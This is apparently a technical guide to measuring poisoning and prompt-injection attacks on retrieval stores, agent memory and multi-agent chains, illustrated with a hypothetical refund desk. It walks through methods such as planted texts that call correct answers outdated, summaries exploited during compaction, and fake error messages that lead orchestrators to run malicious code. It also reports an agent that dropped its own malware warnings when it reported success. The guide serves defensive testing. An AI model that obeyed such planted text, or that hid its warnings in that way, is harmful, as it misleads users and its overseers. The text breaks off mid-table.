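Planting five texts per question takes more work than planting one and is easier to notice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that it also guarantees the attacker a majority. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the five texts retrieved for each of 50 Natural Questions queries, and for most queries fewer than three were relevant. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, its success rate on Natural Questions fell to between 52% and 69%, depending on which of four GPT models answered.

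Their own attack, CorruptRAG, also plants a single text. Besides giving the false answer, the text claims that the correct answer is out of date and that the latest data support the false one. One version fills in a fixed template, and the other has a model rewrite the template as ordinary prose so that the text also affects related questions. The success rate on Natural Questions was between 85% and 97% across the same four models. It stayed about the same when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved texts from 5 to 30.

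They also tried adding more texts with the correct answer to the context. PoisonedRAG's single text then dropped from 69% to 14%, while the two versions of CorruptRAG dropped only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. When correct texts outnumber the planted one, the model usually still follows it if it says the others are out of date, but seldom if it only makes a false statement. The model has good reason to believe that the others are out of date, because a store often holds old and new versions of the same rule and the application needs the model to prefer the new one. The support desk's false refund claim works the same way, and the ticket really is newer than the help article.

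Other single-document attacks differ in how they handle the correct answer. In *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), the planted passage names the correct answer, rejects it and gives a reason. The paper compares this attack with four published single-document attacks on eight models from four vendors, and no attack was the strongest everywhere. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents the false answer as the result of an invented event and attributes it to supposed authorities. Its success did not simply follow how high the planted text ranked, although the evidence is limited to four small models and samples of the full stores.

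*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports lower figures. An automatic judge checked 100 answers per setting and counted those that endorsed the planted claim. In an undefended system, one planted passage produced 35 such answers on HotpotQA and 42 on Natural Questions, while five passages produced 77 and 59. The judge was uncertain about roughly 10 to 25 more answers in each setting. Even when several passages were planted, one of them alone could usually reproduce the result.

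### Newer models, rerankers and mixed stores

Zhurekbay and colleagues found that some kinds of planted text lose more effectiveness than others from one group of models to another. Their own attack was the strongest on all three question sets with Mistral-7B, a small open model, but other attacks did better on some other models. An operator who changes models should therefore repeat the test with several kinds of planted text.

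*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested an attack that needs two planted documents in the same prompt. When both were present, the attack succeeded 46.7% of the time on GPT-5.3, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% on Llama 4. All three rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests few trials per model. They also depend on what counts as success. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 6.7% of cases were safety violations, because the model tended to acknowledge the planted content without giving usable malicious instructions.

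*InceptionRAG* (2026), by contrast, found larger models less resistant. Its attack spreads planted evidence over several documents, which the model has to combine to reach the false conclusion. Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning gave the attacker's answer for 82% to 88% of questions. The paper's explanation is plausible: smaller models often fail to connect the documents, so a better model doesn't automatically make an application safer.

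A retrieved document can mislead a model even when the model can answer correctly without it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested outdated documents, which need no attacker. It reports that GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without documents, but outdated documents misled it in 74 of 83 medical cases, 12 of 46 legal cases, 2 of 18 code cases and 2 of 15 policy cases. In these studies the model could have known the right answer from training. It can learn a small company's refund period only from the store, so published success rates may understate the risk for private facts.

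Rerankers could matter more than the choice of model. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each passage the first search returned, then reorders the passages by score. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the PoisonedRAG attack against six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. With a plain retriever, the attack succeeded 84% to 93% of the time. After they split documents into smaller pieces and added a reranker, it succeeded 12% to 17% of the time.

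Nie and colleagues give two reasons why older attacks do worse when a pipeline splits documents and reranks the results. Splitting can separate the part of a planted text that matches the question from the part that gives the false answer. When PoisonedRAG texts were split into 128-character pieces, the best piece kept a median of 32% of the whole text's similarity score. Rerankers also prefer passages that answer the question coherently on their own, whereas older attacks target only the first search. Nie and colleagues then wrote an attack for this pipeline, making each piece complete in itself and tuning it against a similar reranker that the attacker can run. The success rate returned to between 89% and 96%. When they left the reranker out of the tuning, it was about 56% on GPT-4o.

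The drop to 12–17% is probably larger than most applications would see. These pieces were at most 512 characters long, while many stores use passages of a few hundred tokens, which would hold a short planted ticket whole. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested a different attack and found a smaller effect. A reranker lowered the share of questions with a planted text in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%. Combining the reranker with hybrid retrieval, which also matches keywords, lowered the share to 67.3%, and the attack still succeeded 41.5% of the time. An operator can reasonably add a reranker because it often improves answers, but shouldn't assume that it stops an attacker who expects it.

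The contents of the store also matter. The two-document attack in *Semantic Chameleon* got both documents into the same prompt in 44.4% of cases when the store held posts from a security forum, and it succeeded overall in 11.1%. In a store built for the fact-checking set FEVER, the search returned both documents every time. How often a planted text reaches the prompt depends on what else the store holds on the subject, how the application splits and ranks texts, and how users word their questions, so a benchmark can't give the rate for a particular application.

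### A marker test for the support desk

A team can measure it with marker documents, which are harmless planted texts that leave an unmistakable trace if the model follows them. The quantities fit together as follows:

attack success rate = retrieval rate × obedience rate

The retrieval rate is the share of relevant questions for which the marker reaches the model's prompt. The obedience rate is the share of those cases in which the model follows the marker's instruction. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of relevant questions for which both happen, and this figure is exact when both rates come from the same run.

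The support desk needs two kinds of marker because it faces two kinds of attack. A fact marker is a ticket claiming that the refund period is 37 days, a number that occurs nowhere else in the store. A command marker is a ticket asking whoever answers to include a certain invented word in the reply. Neither would be useful to a thief, but both can reveal the paths that a thief would use. The team can then proceed in these steps:

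1. Copy the whole desk, with all its articles and tickets, the same splitting, embedding model, reranker and k, and the same three models. Replace the refund function with one that only records what B orders, and block outgoing replies.
2. Draw 200 past customer questions about returns at random. Someone who hasn't seen the markers should do this, so that the wording of the questions doesn't leak into the markers. Attach a test order that is 33 days old to each question. Under the real rule B should refuse a refund, and under the marker's rule it should pay.
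3. Run the questions once without any marker, to learn how often B makes the same mistakes by itself.
4. Submit one marker through the public web form, so that it passes through whatever checks and splitting a real ticket would. Run the questions again.
5. For each question, save the passages found by the first search, the passages in B's final prompt, B's reply, any refund order and C's verdict.
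6. Restore the copy before the next question. B's replies go back into the store, so a reply that mentions 37 days would become a second marker and inflate later results.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with markers written in other ways: one with a likely question in front, as in PoisonedRAG, one that calls the thirty-day rule outdated, as in CorruptRAG, and one that names the correct rule and rejects it, as in DenialRAG.

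Saving two lists of passages in step 5 shows the team the reranker's effect. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) measures retrieval only on the raw search results, before any later defence. That is the right measure for comparing attacks on a search engine, but it can overstate how often planted passages reach B, because the reranker may drop some of them.

Suppose a fact marker reached B's prompt for 60 of the 200 questions, and B followed it in 24 of those cases. The retrieval rate is 60/200 = 30%, the obedience rate is 24/60 = 40%, and the attack success rate is 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%. If the desk receives 500 such questions a month, one planted ticket would cause about 60 wrong decisions a month until somebody noticed it.

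Measuring the two rates separately shows how much each change would help. If the desk stopped searching other customers' tickets, this marker's retrieval rate for other customers would fall to zero. A better prompt that halved the obedience rate would leave a 6% success rate. These figures apply only to attacks on other customers. A customer who plants the false rule and then asks about it can word the question to match the ticket, which brings the retrieval rate close to 100%, so each attempt succeeds about 40% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. For attackers who read their own planted text, the team should report the obedience rate by itself.

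To estimate that rate, the team needs a second run in which it inserts the marker into B's prompt by hand, alongside the passages the search would have returned. This run covers the questions for which the search missed the marker. Multiplying the rate at which the model follows the inserted marker by the natural retrieval rate gives only an approximation, because the questions that retrieve the marker may also be the ones on which the model is most likely to follow it.

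### How many questions to ask

A rate measured on a handful of questions says little. A common way of expressing the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For x successes in n trials, with p = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from

(p + z²/2n − z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before z·√. The 74 misled medical answers out of 83 in *Stale-Document Poisoning* give an interval from 81% to 94%, which is narrow enough to act on. The 2 out of 15 on policy questions give one from about 4% to 38%. An operator whose assistant answers policy questions can't conclude from it that GPT-5.5 is safe there.

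In the support desk's invented result, the attack success rate is 12%, with an interval from 8% to 17%. The obedience rate has a wider interval, from 29% to 53%, because it is based only on the 60 questions that retrieved the marker. Estimating a rate near one half to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials, and to within five points about 400. If the marker reaches the prompt for 30% of questions, the team needs more than 300 questions to get 100 trials of obedience. Forced insertion needs fewer questions when retrieval is rare.

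A result of zero successes needs the most careful interpretation. If the true success rate is p, the probability of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n. Zero successes in 20 trials is therefore compatible with an attack that works about one time in seven, while zero in 300 trials lowers the limit to 1%. The limit applies only to the markers and questions that the team tried.

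Testing different questions is more useful than repeating the same one, because the wording affects both retrieval and the model's choice. *Stale-Document Poisoning* ran most of its combinations once with the model's randomness switched off, and estimated uncertainty by resampling the questions. That suits a comparison between models, but the desk should keep the randomness setting it uses with customers and repeat a few dozen questions several times to see how much the answers vary.

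### Results that look safer than they are

A single success rate over all questions can obscure the fact that a model follows planted text every time it sees it. *GuardRAG* (2026), for example, counts an attack as failed when the search never returned the planted text, for defended and undefended systems alike. This is a fair measure of the whole system, but a 3% success rate could mean that the search returned the planted text for 3% of questions and the model always followed it, or that the search always returned it and the model followed it 3% of the time. In the first case, an attacker who learns to write text that is retrieved more often can raise the rate more than thirtyfold. PoisonedRAG followed this pattern, as its success rate fell when a reranker was added and recovered once Nie and colleagues adapted the attack.

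The choice of topic can mislead in a similar way. If the team tests only refunds, and the document store has twelve help articles on refunds, correct passages may outnumber the marker, as they did in the trial where PoisonedRAG's single text fell to 14%. The team should also test a subject with one short article and a subject with none. A marker that only gives commands can mislead too, because a model may ignore every command in a ticket and still answer with the ticket's refund period.

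Counting attack successes by exact text match makes mistakes in both directions. In tests by Zou and colleagues, the automatic check counted a success for the attacker when a reply said the false composer of a musical belonged to an alternate universe and then gave the correct one. It also missed a real success because the planted text had the numeral 2 and the model wrote "two". The overall difference was small. With GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the automatic check found a 97% success rate and human readers found 92%.

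A language model can judge replies instead, but its judgments also need checking. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, human auditors agreed with the judge in 64 of 69 clear cases on whether an answer endorsed the planted claim, but in only 50 of 68 on whether it endorsed the reference answer. The labels were uncertain in another 26 and 30 cases, respectively. The desk's team should read every uncertain reply and a random sample of the rest.

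Some apparent successes are not caused by the planted text. One audit in the same study found 27 answers that endorsed the attacker's claim, but only 22 were new cases that depended on the planted passages. At the support desk, B might approve a few late refunds because its instructions are too lenient. The run without markers in step 3 reveals these cases, which the team could otherwise wrongly attribute to the store.

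The test should use the refund log to determine whether the fact marker succeeded, with the reply text as supporting evidence. Checking only the replies is the most dangerous shortcut for this desk, because B might order the refund and then write a polite message that doesn't mention any number of days, or C might hold the reply after the money has gone out.

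## Test what an agent's memory keeps

The marker test for the support desk keeps model B's saved replies from affecting later questions, but an agent with a memory saves its own text on purpose. A document store returns a passage roughly as written, whereas a language model usually decides what goes into an agent's memory and rewrites it. Later sessions receive the result as a record of the agent's own work. By then the attacker's wording may have disappeared, along with any sign that an outsider supplied it.

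Before a search can retrieve a planted instruction from memory, the agent has to write it there. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the planted text, or some version of it, gets into memory, and it adds a factor to the formula for marker documents:

attack success rate = write rate × retrieval rate × obedience rate

In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured all three in 486 test cases set in a simulated shop, travel service and financial service. In each case the agent received the attacker's request and could save something from it. The researchers then ended the session, discarded everything except the saved files and data, and made a harmless request in a new session. Across five models, 41.9% of attempts achieved the attacker's goal.

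Attacks on GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded at similar overall rates but mostly failed at different stages. In the shop, GLM-5.1 saved the planted text in only 37.0% of attempts, but it retrieved 93.3% of what it saved and acted on all of that, for an overall success rate of 34.6%. Llama-3.1-8B saved 96.3%, retrieved 74.4% of that and acted on 39.6% of what it retrieved, for an overall rate of 28.4%. An attacker who found wording that GLM-5.1 reliably saved would succeed almost every time, but wording that is more likely to be saved would help little against Llama.

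When saved text failed to reappear, the agent usually hadn't searched its memory at all (79.4% of such failures). A slightly different question might have prompted a search, so the text stayed out of those answers by luck. Success also varied with the attacker's aim, from 73.6% for planting facts to 35.5% for causing unwanted actions and 6.8% for changing which option the agent prefers. Knowledge poisoning is therefore at least as serious a threat to a memory as it is to a document store.

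### Four ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways an agent writes to its memory. An agent may save something because a text tells it to, or because its system prompt tells it to keep whatever seems relevant. It may summarise a long session and save the summary. Some agents also turn a completed task into a skill, a saved procedure that they follow when a similar task comes up.

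The researchers planted text for each channel in 3,240 test cases on two agents with long-term memory, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. They checked whether the agent had saved the instruction or a paraphrase of it, then opened a new session and made a related request. The "acted on" figures in the table are shares of the cases in which the agent had saved the text.

| What the attacker planted | OpenClaw saved | OpenClaw acted on | Hermes saved | Hermes acted on |
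|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct order to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| An order that waits for the user to give a common reply | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| A claim repeated until it enters a summary | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A false fact that looks worth keeping | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| A false record of a successful task | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A task that the agent turns into a skill | no such channel | – | 58% | 62% |

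Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives a success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes with the same model. Hermes saves to memory more readily. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's memory reaches the prompt only when the model calls a search tool. Xie and colleagues found the same difference in their own agent, where automatically loaded memory reached the prompt every time and memory the agent had to look up reached it about half the time.

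An assessor should therefore find out which memory files load into every prompt before testing anything else. Cisco's poisoned notes in Claude Code were effective partly because they were in such a file. Text in these files reaches the model without a search, so the attacker doesn't have to guess what the user will ask about.

The absolute figures could differ in a live product. Dash and colleagues used one model. For e-mail, Slack and web pages, they put the planted text beside the user's request in a block labelled as external data, so the agent didn't have to fetch it with a tool.

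### Summaries written when the context window fills

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation nears that limit or a session ends, many agents have the model summarize the conversation and save the result, a step called compaction. Dash and colleagues point out that the prompts for this step usually don't ask the model to separate what the user said from what came from a web page or e-mail. The summary then presents an outsider's claim the same way as the user's wishes.

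An attacker can exploit compaction in two ways without telling the model to remember anything. Repeating a claim across several documents, word for word or in paraphrase, makes it seem important, so the model is more likely to keep it. Making a document long enough to fill the context window triggers the summary while the planted text is still in view. The attacker can work out the necessary length from published context limits. Hermes also compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, around 350 words. The repeated claim entered the summary and later affected the agent in about 60% of attempts on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw, based on multiplying the two rates in the table.

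Many agent tests would miss this channel because they give the agent one short document per session, so the context window never fills. At least one planted text should arrive in a long thread that makes the claim in several messages.

Skills may give the attacker more influence over time. Hermes revises a skill after using it and treats steps that ran without an error as sound, so Dash and colleagues expect later revisions to build on a planted step. They infer this from the design, since their experiment measured whether the agent saved and reused the skill but didn't follow it through repeated revisions.

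### One poisoned tool result, followed for many sessions

A trial with one later session can't show how long a planted memory lasts. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 155 trajectories, each a sequence of tasks that an agent works through in separate sessions with one memory. The tasks come from AgentDojo, an existing test set, and involve office work, travel, banking and Slack. Of the trajectories, 93 stay within one domain and have 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix all four domains and have 5 to 60 sessions. The last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after the memory has taken in a history of ordinary conversations averaging 48 sessions.

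At the start of each session, the memory system retrieves stored content selected as relevant to the task. The agent works on the task with tools, and the memory system then processes a transcript and updates itself. In most runs, the researchers appended a payload to one tool result in the first session, as if the agent had read it in a message or document. The payload is an instruction to take an action, such as sending a particular e-mail, transferring ten dollars or recommending a certain hotel. The attacker acts only once, so the payload can affect later sessions only through the memory.

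The table shows the results for trajectories within one domain, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. "Retrieved" and "later tasks affected" are shares of all tasks after the planting session. "Runs affected" is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session.

| Memory system | Saved | Retrieved | Obeyed once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected | Runs affected, optimised payload |
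|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% | 40% |

In the A-MEM row, planted text reached the prompt in 89.84% of later tasks, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 23.39% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives 21.0%, which agrees with the 21.02% of later tasks in which Yang and colleagues found that both happened. The write rate isn't a separate factor, because the retrieval rate covers all runs, including those in which the system saved nothing.

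The risk to a whole run is harder to calculate. If every later task had an independent 21% risk, about 75% of runs of these lengths would include at least one successful attack, but the researchers observed 46%. The successes must therefore cluster, with the agent obeying repeatedly in some runs and never in others. An operator who reviews a few sessions from each of many users could easily see only the unaffected ones.

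Some of the clustering may come from copies. When the agent obeys planted text, the memory system also saves a record of that session, so a later session can retrieve both the original text and the agent's account of following it. Yang and colleagues call the survival of the original entries persistence and the creation of new ones propagation. With A-MEM and plain payloads, 60% of the sessions that retrieved planted text found only the original, 8% only copies and 32% both. With optimised payloads, 50% found both. The researchers suggest several entries make an instruction look like an established rule, but they show only that copies and obedience rise together.

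### What an adaptive attacker gains

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, generated the optimised payloads. It received a description of each memory system, proposed a payload, received the payload's results on practice tasks with different tools, and revised it. This adaptive attack increased the number of affected runs for all five systems.

Optimising the payloads helped at the stage where each system had been resistant. Mem0 had been dropping many payloads when it extracted facts, and its write rate rose from 61% to 77%. Letta had already saved and retrieved most of them, but the agent seldom obeyed. Its obedience rate rose from 24% to 64%, and the share of affected runs rose from 17% to 51%. An operator who tested only plain payloads would have counted Letta among the safest systems. The optimised payloads also worked on three models they had not been optimised for. With one of those models,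 GPT-5.4-mini, they affected 49% of Memora's later tasks, compared with 30% with GPT-5.6-Luna.

Testing only the session in which the agent reads the planted text would underestimate these attacks. With optimised payloads, the agent carried out the goal more often in an average later task than in the planting session, for every memory system. With A-MEM, for example, it did so in 44% of later tasks and 19% of planting sessions. With plain payloads, it did so more often in the planting session.

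Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, found a wider gap. They hid a rule in a document that a user gives to an agent with an unrelated question. The rule tells the agent to add an action that leaks data whenever it later does a certain kind of task. Claude Code running Qwen3-Max leaked data in 6.4% of the sessions in which it read the document, but in 70.0% of later sessions. The 70.0% apparently covers only sessions that began with the rule in memory, since some of the study's leak rates for later sessions exceed the rate at which the agent saved the rule. The agent saved the rule 61.7% of the time, so about 43% of attempts would succeed from start to finish. On OpenClaw, the same model leaked data more often in the session in which it read the document (43.3%) than in later sessions (30.8%), so neither rate can be used in place of the other.

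### Why the memory systems differ

Four of the five systems in MemoryDojo saved the plain payload almost every time, so most of the difference between systems arises after saving. A-MEM keeps each session as a note and can return much of the original text. Memora extracts short facts but links them to the sessions they came from, so a search that finds a harmless fact may also return the whole poisoned session. Graphiti also stores the session, but its search returns only statements about how people and things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the payload word for word, but none of the statements its search returned contained it.

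This made Graphiti the hardest system to exploit in most of the tests, but the protection was not a deliberate security measure. A developer who changed its search to return full sessions would probably lose that protection without noticing. Planted text that is never retrieved also stays in the store, where a different search could find it.

An attack's effect on Letta depends on what has happened before it. Letta keeps a short core memory that is always in the prompt and larger archives that it searches. A payload that enters the core memory stays effective. In the mixed trajectories, Letta's share of affected tasks remained around 15% even more than 30 sessions after planting, while the shares for the other four systems declined. But a payload that arrives late may not get into the core memory. When the researchers planted it halfway through the single-domain trajectories, the share of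 affected runs fell from 51% to 12% with Letta but stayed at about 39% with Mem0.

Earlier conversations had a similar effect. The next table compares the mixed trajectories with and without about 50 earlier sessions in memory.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, empty memory | Later tasks affected, with history | Runs affected, empty memory | Runs affected, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
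| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 47% | 31% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60% | 45% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25% | 13% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32% | 22% |

Genuine memories compete with the planted one for retrieval. With the history, A-MEM and Memora retrieved planted text about 30 percentage points less often, while their obedience rates barely changed. The risk for a single task fell to 5.3%, but a run in this set has 21 later tasks on average, so about one task per run is still affected. For an agent that can move money, the share of runs affected, 45%, is more relevant than the rate per task.

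Yang and colleagues don't state whether these mixed runs used plain or optimised payloads. Letta's results suggest optimised ones, because its obedience rate on tasks in the payload's own domain (66%) is close to the rate for optimised payloads in single-domain runs and far above the rate for plain ones.

### Memory that many users share

In these studies, the agent reads the planted text from an outside source. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can also plant memories just by asking the agent questions. The attack, MINJA, works on agents that save each question with the reasoning that answered it and later show the model the most similar past cases as examples. It requires all users to share the same memory, a setup the researchers describe as common.

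Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's records agent to return patient B's data whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks ordinary questions about A and adds a remark implying that A's data are now under B's number. The agent reasons from that remark, and its memory saves the question with the reasoning. The attacker then repeats this with shorter remarks, and the agent keeps making the false connection because it now has its own earlier answers as examples. The memory ends up holding normal-looking questions about A, each followed by reasoning that leads to B, and a nurse's question about A will closely resemble them.

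Dong and colleagues tried this on a shopping agent, a medical-records agent and a question-answering agent. Across the three, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim produced the attacker's reasoning. Swapping one patient for another worked 57% of the time, and swapping one medicine for another worked 90% of the time.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes these test conditions as idealised, mainly because the agents began with little or nothing in memory. When the researchers repeated the patient swap with an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. After they added six genuine memories, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The rates rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten memories per question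 instead of three. The researchers conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison this way.

The two papers disagree less than it seems from their percentages. Dong and colleagues had also added genuine records, up to 100 questions from other users, but in their main tests these had nothing to do with the victim. As the number of other questions rose from 25 to 100, the patient swap fell from 69% to 31%, while the medicine swap stayed near 90% and the shopping attack near 98%. The patient swap probably fell because questions about different patients are worded so similarly that they crowd out the planted ones.

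Memories that closely resemble the victim's question seem to protect the agent, and the size of the memory matters much less. The agent has no such memories for a new patient, however many records the hospital holds. Sunil and colleagues also gave their attacker only two to four planting questions, compared with fifteen in most of the original tests, and they tested one pair of patients with one question. Their agent ranked memories by edit distance, the number of characters that differ, while the original study mostly compared meaning. Their result is good evidence that testing with an empty memory exaggerates the danger, but it doesn't show that an agent with a full memory is safe.

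### A test that continues after the planting

If the support desk lets model B keep notes on cases it has handled and read them when it answers new tickets, the marker test needs a longer version in which the memory carries over between sessions.

1. Make a copy of the desk that includes B's real notes. An empty memory would make retrieval too easy, and an old, crowded one might hide how the desk behaved in its first months.
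2. Choose 40 past tickets and fix their order. Put a refund question at positions 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and fill the other places with unrelated tickets. Run the sequence once without a marker.
3. Restore the copy and submit one marker through the web form, in a session of its own. The fact marker with the 37-day refund period can serve again. Other runs should use a rule that asks for an invented word in the record of every refund, and a long thread in which several messages mention 37 days, so that B has to summarise it.
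4. End the session, discard the conversation, and compare the notes before and after. Look for the meaning as well as the words, since B may have rewritten the claim. Save this state of the memory.
5. Run the 40 tickets in order without restoring anything between them. For each one, save the notes that reached B's prompt, B's reply and any refund order, and record whether each planted note dates from the planting session or a later one.
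6. Restore the copy from step 1 and repeat with different markers and ticket orders, at least 30 times in all. In some runs, plant the marker after ticket 20.
7. For every run in which B followed the marker, go back to the state saved in step 4, delete the planted note and run the same tickets again.

The last step checks whether the note caused the behaviour. *MemPoison* (2026) includes the same control, and removing the planted record from the retrieved memories reduced its measure of poisoned behaviour to below 3% at every difficulty level. If B still pays late refunds after the deletion, and didn't do so in the run without a marker, another entry is probably the cause. Deleting the note from the final state instead would show whether B's later notes have become carriers, which determines how hard the clean-up will be.

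The test should include markers in every format that strangers can send to the desk. Huang and colleagues found that OpenClaw saved the planted rule from 99% of plain texts, 67% of PDFs and 55% of images, so testing with images alone would understate the risk.

Suppose B saved the marker in 18 of 30 runs, a write rate of 60%. Those 18 runs included 108 refund questions, and the marker reached the prompt for 54 of them, a retrieval rate of 50%. B followed it in 27 of those cases, an obedience rate of 50%. The attack success rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%, or 27 of the 180 refund questions across all runs. If the 27 cases occurred in eight of the 30 runs, 27% of runs were affected.

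The questions in a run share a memory, so the 180 questions aren't independent trials, and the run is the safer unit for estimating uncertainty. Eight affected runs out of 30 give a Wilson interval from 14% to 44%. Even if none of the 30 runs were affected, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, although B had answered 1,200 tickets.

Asking the refund question at six positions shows how the effect changes over time. A rate that falls steadily between tickets 1 and 40 suggests that newer notes are displacing the marker, as in most of the systems Yang and colleagues tested. This would happen sooner at a busier desk. If the rate is as high at ticket 40 as at ticket 1, the marker has probably reached a part of the memory that loads into every prompt, and waiting won't remove it.

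## Trace where one model's output enters another model

An agent's memory carries text between sessions, and text also passes between models within a single request. At the support desk, model A summarizes customer messages for model B, which pays refunds, so a customer who writes only to A can influence B through the summary.

### The chain as a composition

Let u be a ticket that contains an injection, and let s_A and s_B be the operator's instructions to the two models. B also reads other text x, such as passages from the store. The models compute

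a = A(s_A, u)

b = B(s_B, x, a) = B(s_B, x, A(s_A, u))

The ticket u need not appear anywhere in B's prompt, but B's output b still depends on it. A search of B's prompt for the customer's words may find nothing, because A has rewritten them. An attacker can hijack B through A if four conditions hold:

1. A passes the instruction on. It may do this because it obeys the injection, or because it summarises accurately and reports what the customer asked for.
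2. The hand-off preserves the instruction. Free text has room for one, whereas a program that accepts only one of five ticket categories from A leaves none.
3. B treats the relayed text as an instruction.
4. B can do something that the attacker can't do directly, such as paying out money or reading another customer's data.

The last condition determines how much damage a hijack does. The other three determine how often it happens, and a team can measure them with two rates:

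chain success rate = relay rate × obedience rate

The relay rate is the share of poisoned tickets whose instruction is still present after A's rewriting and the hand-off. The obedience rate is the share of those relayed instructions that B follows. If A relays 20% of injections and B obeys 10% of those, then 1,000 poisoned tickets produce 200 summaries containing the instruction, and B follows 20 of them, for a chain success rate of 2%. A test with that result would give a Wilson interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. Tickets are free to send, and even at 2%, an attacker who sent 100 poisoned tickets would have an 87% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

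One agent can pass another its internal state instead of text. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) studies systems in which a subagent, a helper that another agent calls for part of a task, returns the internal state it computed while reading, and the main agent continues from that state. In these experiments, the main agent's developers had trained it to ignore instructions in untrusted data. That training was meant for a model that reads the data itself, but here the main agent answers without reading them.

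### Measure B on what A actually wrote

Testing B by pasting the original injections into its prompt can overestimate or underestimate how often it obeys injections that reach it through another model's output.

One reason is that A's relay is selective. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 tickets contain blunt commands and 500 contain instructions worded like a customer's request. A drops all the commands and relays 200 of the requests. B ignores blunt commands but obeys requests 10% of the time. If B were tested on all 1,000 original texts, it would obey 5%, and multiplying that by A's 20% relay rate would predict a chain success rate of 1%. The real rate is 2%, because A relays only the kind of instruction that B sometimes obeys.

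Model A also changes the wording, which may weaken an injection, as rephrasing did in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, or strengthen it. For example, a customer's demand for a refund is easy to recognise, but if A summarises it as "a refund is due", it reads like a colleague's finding.

The same text can affect a model differently depending on how it arrives. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) gave models the same false report, byte for byte, through two channels. The models adopted it in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it came back as a subagent's result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a fellow agent. The desk should therefore run its marker tickets through A, save the summaries, and have the application itself place them in B's prompt with the usual headings. Someone should read the summaries for meaning, as in the memory test. If A relays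 20% of the instructions, the team needs about 500 poisoned tickets to get 100 relayed instructions.

### From a summariser to a model that acts

The desk's A and B are an example of the most common pattern, in which one model reads outside text and another acts on what the first reports. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this pattern in AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In most of these systems, an orchestrator, a model that divides up the work, decides which agent acts next. The user made a harmless request, such as asking the system to look at a web page. The page contained a fake error message saying that the content would be available only after a further step. When the system took that step, it ran the attacker's program, which would have given the attacker control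 of the computer.

Depending on the orchestrator, the attack succeeded an average of 45% to 64% of the time across four models from OpenAI and Google. Three older injection templates, which give orders openly, succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. The contrast is clearest for GPT-4o. A system running on it never ran malicious code when the researchers asked outright, but the false error report succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials. Each of these rates comes from 60 runs.

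Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, such as status reports and error messages. An orchestrator has to act on metadata to recover from real errors, such as a file that fails to open. An injection worded as an error report therefore resembles the messages that the system must act on. The attack is still untrusted text that steers a model, so an assessor should include fake error reports among the test texts, even though the researchers treat the attack as distinct from indirect prompt injection.

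The hand-off can also lose information that would have protected the system. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to the code. It then reported success to the orchestrator but left out the warnings, and the orchestrator told it to run the program.

All four models date from 2024, and newer models resist injection better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built MultiAgentDojo by dividing AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models with no added defence.

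| Model in every agent | Attack success |
|---|---|
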